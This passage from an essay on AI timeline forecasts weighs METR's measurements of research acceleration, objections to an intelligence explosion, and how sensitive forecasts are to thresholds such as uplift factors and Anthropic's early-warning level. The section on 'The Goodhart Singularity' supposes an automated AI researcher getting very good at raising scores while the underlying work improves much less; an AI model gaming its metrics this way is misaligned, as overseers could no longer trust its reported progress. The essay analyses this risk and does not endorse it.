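METR measured progress on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. It was less certain how far the acceleration carried over to messier work, and gave this as one reason its estimate of the acceleration might be too high. It also saw reasons the estimate might be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

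In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam had already questioned the evidence for an intelligence explosion, using data on real work at OpenAI and Google. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks. This objection is important because a SAR would have to do real research, not just score well on tests that resemble it. METR's study is harder to dismiss than published benchmark scores because it includes unreleased models and interviews with the people using them. But it doesn't refute Naam, since it concerns another company and mainly measures well-specified tasks.

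Both findings could be true. AI might save researchers much time on programming and routine analysis, and so speed up the whole company, while remaining poor at complete research problems. In that case an AC could arrive on schedule and a SAR much later. The outcome would depend on research taste, which is the hardest of the model's inputs to measure because it may take months to find out whether a researcher's judgement was right.

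### From AI research to other work

*The Goodhart Singularity* raises a different doubt about whether automated AI research would produce skill in other fields at all. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. An automated researcher has to judge its experiments by some score, but it may take years to learn whether a legal strategy or a company reorganisation worked. The researcher could therefore become extremely good at raising scores while the underlying work improved much less. Cunningham and colleagues raised a similar worry about narrow research abilities.

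*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an early response to METR's time horizons, argues that models able to do month-long programming tasks might still struggle in other fields, and might improve more slowly there. Its main example was a set of visual puzzles that people solve in minutes but models could hardly do at all. Models have since become very good at newer puzzles from the foundation that made them, so weakness in one field need not last. But puzzles are easier to train for than most office work because their answers can be checked.

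Supporters of the forecast can answer that better AI research could do more than add training on the same kind of test. Kokotajlo thinks the most plausible limits of current AI are that it needs too much data to learn and doesn't keep learning while it works. If automated researchers overcame both, AI could learn a new job from a modest amount of experience, as people do, and a shortage of data in law or management would matter much less. Skill at research would then transfer to other work indirectly, by producing a better way to learn it.

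That seems possible, but the forecast requires it to happen very fast. If a SAR comes before a TED-AI, a TED-AI before 2028 can't be more likely than a SAR by then. The most confident forecaster gives a TED-AI before 2028 a 65 per cent chance, and so must think that a SAR arriving in 2027 has at least a 65 per cent chance of leading to a TED-AI before the year ends. If the SAR arrives in September, as in one of the group's extrapolations, that leaves about four months to train new models to match top experts in virtually every kind of mental work. This is the least supported step in the forecast, because it depends on the part of the model that its makers call very rough.

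### Small changes in a threshold

A short forecast is also unusually sensitive to the exact definition of the milestone, though the difference is small in this case. In August the forecasters used an uplift of 20 for the AC in their simple calculation, while their full model put it at 32. Starting from Kokotajlo's present uplift of 2, the higher figure lengthens the wait from 21 months to 25.

Suppose instead that uplift is already 12, as Anthropic's staff reported in October, and still takes five months to double. Reaching an uplift of 20 would then take 5 × log₂(19/11), or about 4 months, while reaching 32 would take 7.5 months and reaching 60 about a year. The staff's answers are too unreliable for these to be real forecasts, but the calculations show how disagreement over the required uplift, which once seemed minor, can double or triple the forecast wait when the milestone is close.

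The standard of reliability matters in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was almost eleven times as long at 50 per cent success as at 80 per cent. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches a given task length about 14 months later at 80 per cent than at 50 per cent. That delay is a modest addition to a forecast for the 2040s, but it is longer than the whole wait for a SAR in most of the group's November calculations.

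Anthropic's risk report shows how much can depend on exactly where a threshold is set. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
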